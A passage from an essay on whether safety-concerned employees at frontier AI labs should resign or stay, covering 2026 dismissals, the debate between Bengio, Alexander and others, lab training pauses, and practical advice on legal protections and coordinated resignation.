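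Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a clear written policy that its staff routinely ignore, and then enforce it when a manager gets angry. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened here without seeing the policy and the messages. OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers, after checking it for anything sensitive.

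Whoever is right, the dismissals make objecting riskier for those who remain. The three wrote that if conduct that was normal last month can now get someone suddenly dismissed, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. A cautious employee would probably tell outside evaluators less.

### The argument over quitting

On the day the three published their letter, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. Bengio (2026) concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but thinks their work isn't slowing the race enough. He admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue research he loved. He is also recruiting researchers for LawZero, his nonprofit, which has more than $200 million from Canada and Germany to build safer AI.

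Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposes the idea that safety-minded employees should quit whatever their role and however their company compares with its rivals. In his fallback plan, careful companies stop at the last moment and use their lead to work on safety. This requires strong alignment teams and someone to make sure the companies follow through. If the people who care most about safety have left by then, the company may release the model instead.

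In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) adds that talented engineers are competing for these jobs, so any job someone refuses will go to an equally good engineer who doesn't care about existential risk.

#### Does leaving withdraw talent?

So far, resigning has mostly moved talent around. The people who left OpenAI in 2024 joined a rival or founded a new one, and former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. In Gan's model, an extra competitor makes every lab race harder, so leaving to found a new lab can add to the danger. Bengio is instead asking people to leave the race altogether. If one capabilities researcher does, it will barely slow a company with thousands of staff, but losing a few hundred might slow it.

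Threatening to leave may also work less well than it used to. Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) describes how tech workers' power over their employers has declined, largely because of AI. Google's staff had more of that power in 2018, when their protest ended the Maven contract.

#### Does it alert the public?

Mowshowitz thinks quitting while raising the alarm "obviously works", and Coxon's case supports him. But Sharma's letter and Leike's posts got much less attention, so quitting this way works sometimes. Leaving is also the only way to solve a credibility problem. Buterin writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* that when people fear that AI will destroy the world and keep building it at full speed, a natural reaction is to ask whether they are in "some kind of death cult".

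Coxon's warning was much harder to dismiss because Hubinger and Marks confirmed it while still working at Anthropic. If they had left two years earlier, critics could have said their knowledge was out of date. The warning's effect therefore depended on Hubinger and Marks staying as well as on Coxon leaving.

#### Does it remove the people who would push for caution?

The 2024 departures clearly left OpenAI with fewer people who would object, at least for a while. Yet the company paused training and shelved a model in August and September 2026, which would be surprising if it had lost all of them. New and returning staff had filled some of the gap. Wang came back to OpenAI in 2025 and coined the term "pacing", which the July letter's organisers adopted, and 394 OpenAI employees signed that letter. Korbak and Balesni also joined after the 2024 departures. Halberstadt is therefore too pessimistic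 about replacements, since people keep applying for these jobs partly because they worry about AI.

Insiders have had some success. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to concerns like those in the July letter. According to Parekh (2026), Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at both companies no longer believed their most capable models could be safely released. Anthropic announced its six-week delay on 30 November. Nobody has shown that the employees caused the delay, but it is what one would expect if objecting from inside were effective.

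The former employees interviewed by New York Magazine were less encouraging. According to Huxiu's summary, leaders listened carefully, promised to change and then didn't. Johnson treated his doubters the same way. But people who got what they wanted would have been less likely to leave, so former employees are a poor sample for judging how often objecting works.

Douglas (2026) argues in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* that money and status in AI safety pull people towards working with the labs. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has never directly paid for campaigns to pause AI. One of its biggest early grants in effect bought a seat on OpenAI's board, and the board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 showed how quickly such influence can disappear. If salary, friends and future employers all give someone reasons to stay, they should discount their own conclusion that staying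 is best.

Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify the employee's job. Somebody who makes models more capable adds directly to the danger and usually has little say in decisions, so the case for leaving is strong and the company loses little caution when they go. Somebody who can delay a release has more reason to stay, as long as management still listens. The decision is hardest for safety researchers who have no such power. Many could do similar work at METR or a government institute, but they would lose access to the newest models.

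### What to work out before resigning

It is easier to judge how replaceable someone is from how many good people applied for the last vacancy, and how long it stayed open, than from general talk about talent. If a capabilities researcher resigns with two years left on a project and her employer needs six months to replace her, the project loses about a quarter of her remaining work. A safety researcher should consider which colleague would inherit her job and whether that person would have raised the same objections.

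She can measure her influence by writing down her last ten objections and what changed after each, not counting friendly meetings. If two or three were followed by real changes, she has more power than most outside critics. If none were, she should ask what she expects to be different next year. Halberstadt recommends setting red lines publicly before taking the job. A private list with dates is weaker but still makes it harder to keep finding reasons to stay.

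Staff who plan to disclose evidence need legal advice. Coxon revealed no technical secrets and mostly reported what people believed, which was enough because colleagues confirmed it. Someone with a specific allegation needs documents she can lawfully show to someone. California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers with power to act, but it doesn't give them a general right to brief journalists or evaluators. Staff who work with outside evaluators should get written permission for what they share. They should also read any exit agreement before assuming they can speak freely, because some companies have made departing staff choose between their vested shares and the freedom to criticise.

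Five people who resign together over the same stated demand are much harder to replace or dismiss as cranks than five who leave one by one over a year. But people willing to resign together can't easily find each other without alerting management. One solution is a joint resignation letter, held by a lawyer, that takes effect only when, say, fifty people have signed. Nobody has to resign first, and if only twelve sign, they keep their jobs.

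The last thing to settle is what to do after leaving. One person in the New York Magazine interviews had a four-step plan in which the third step was roughly to tell everyone and the fourth was blank. Benton went to METR, and others have gone to LawZero or to AVERI, an organisation that former lab employees set up to audit AI companies. Savings and the vesting date also matter. Coxon would have been richer if he had waited another two months, but he couldn't have told reporters that he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's success.
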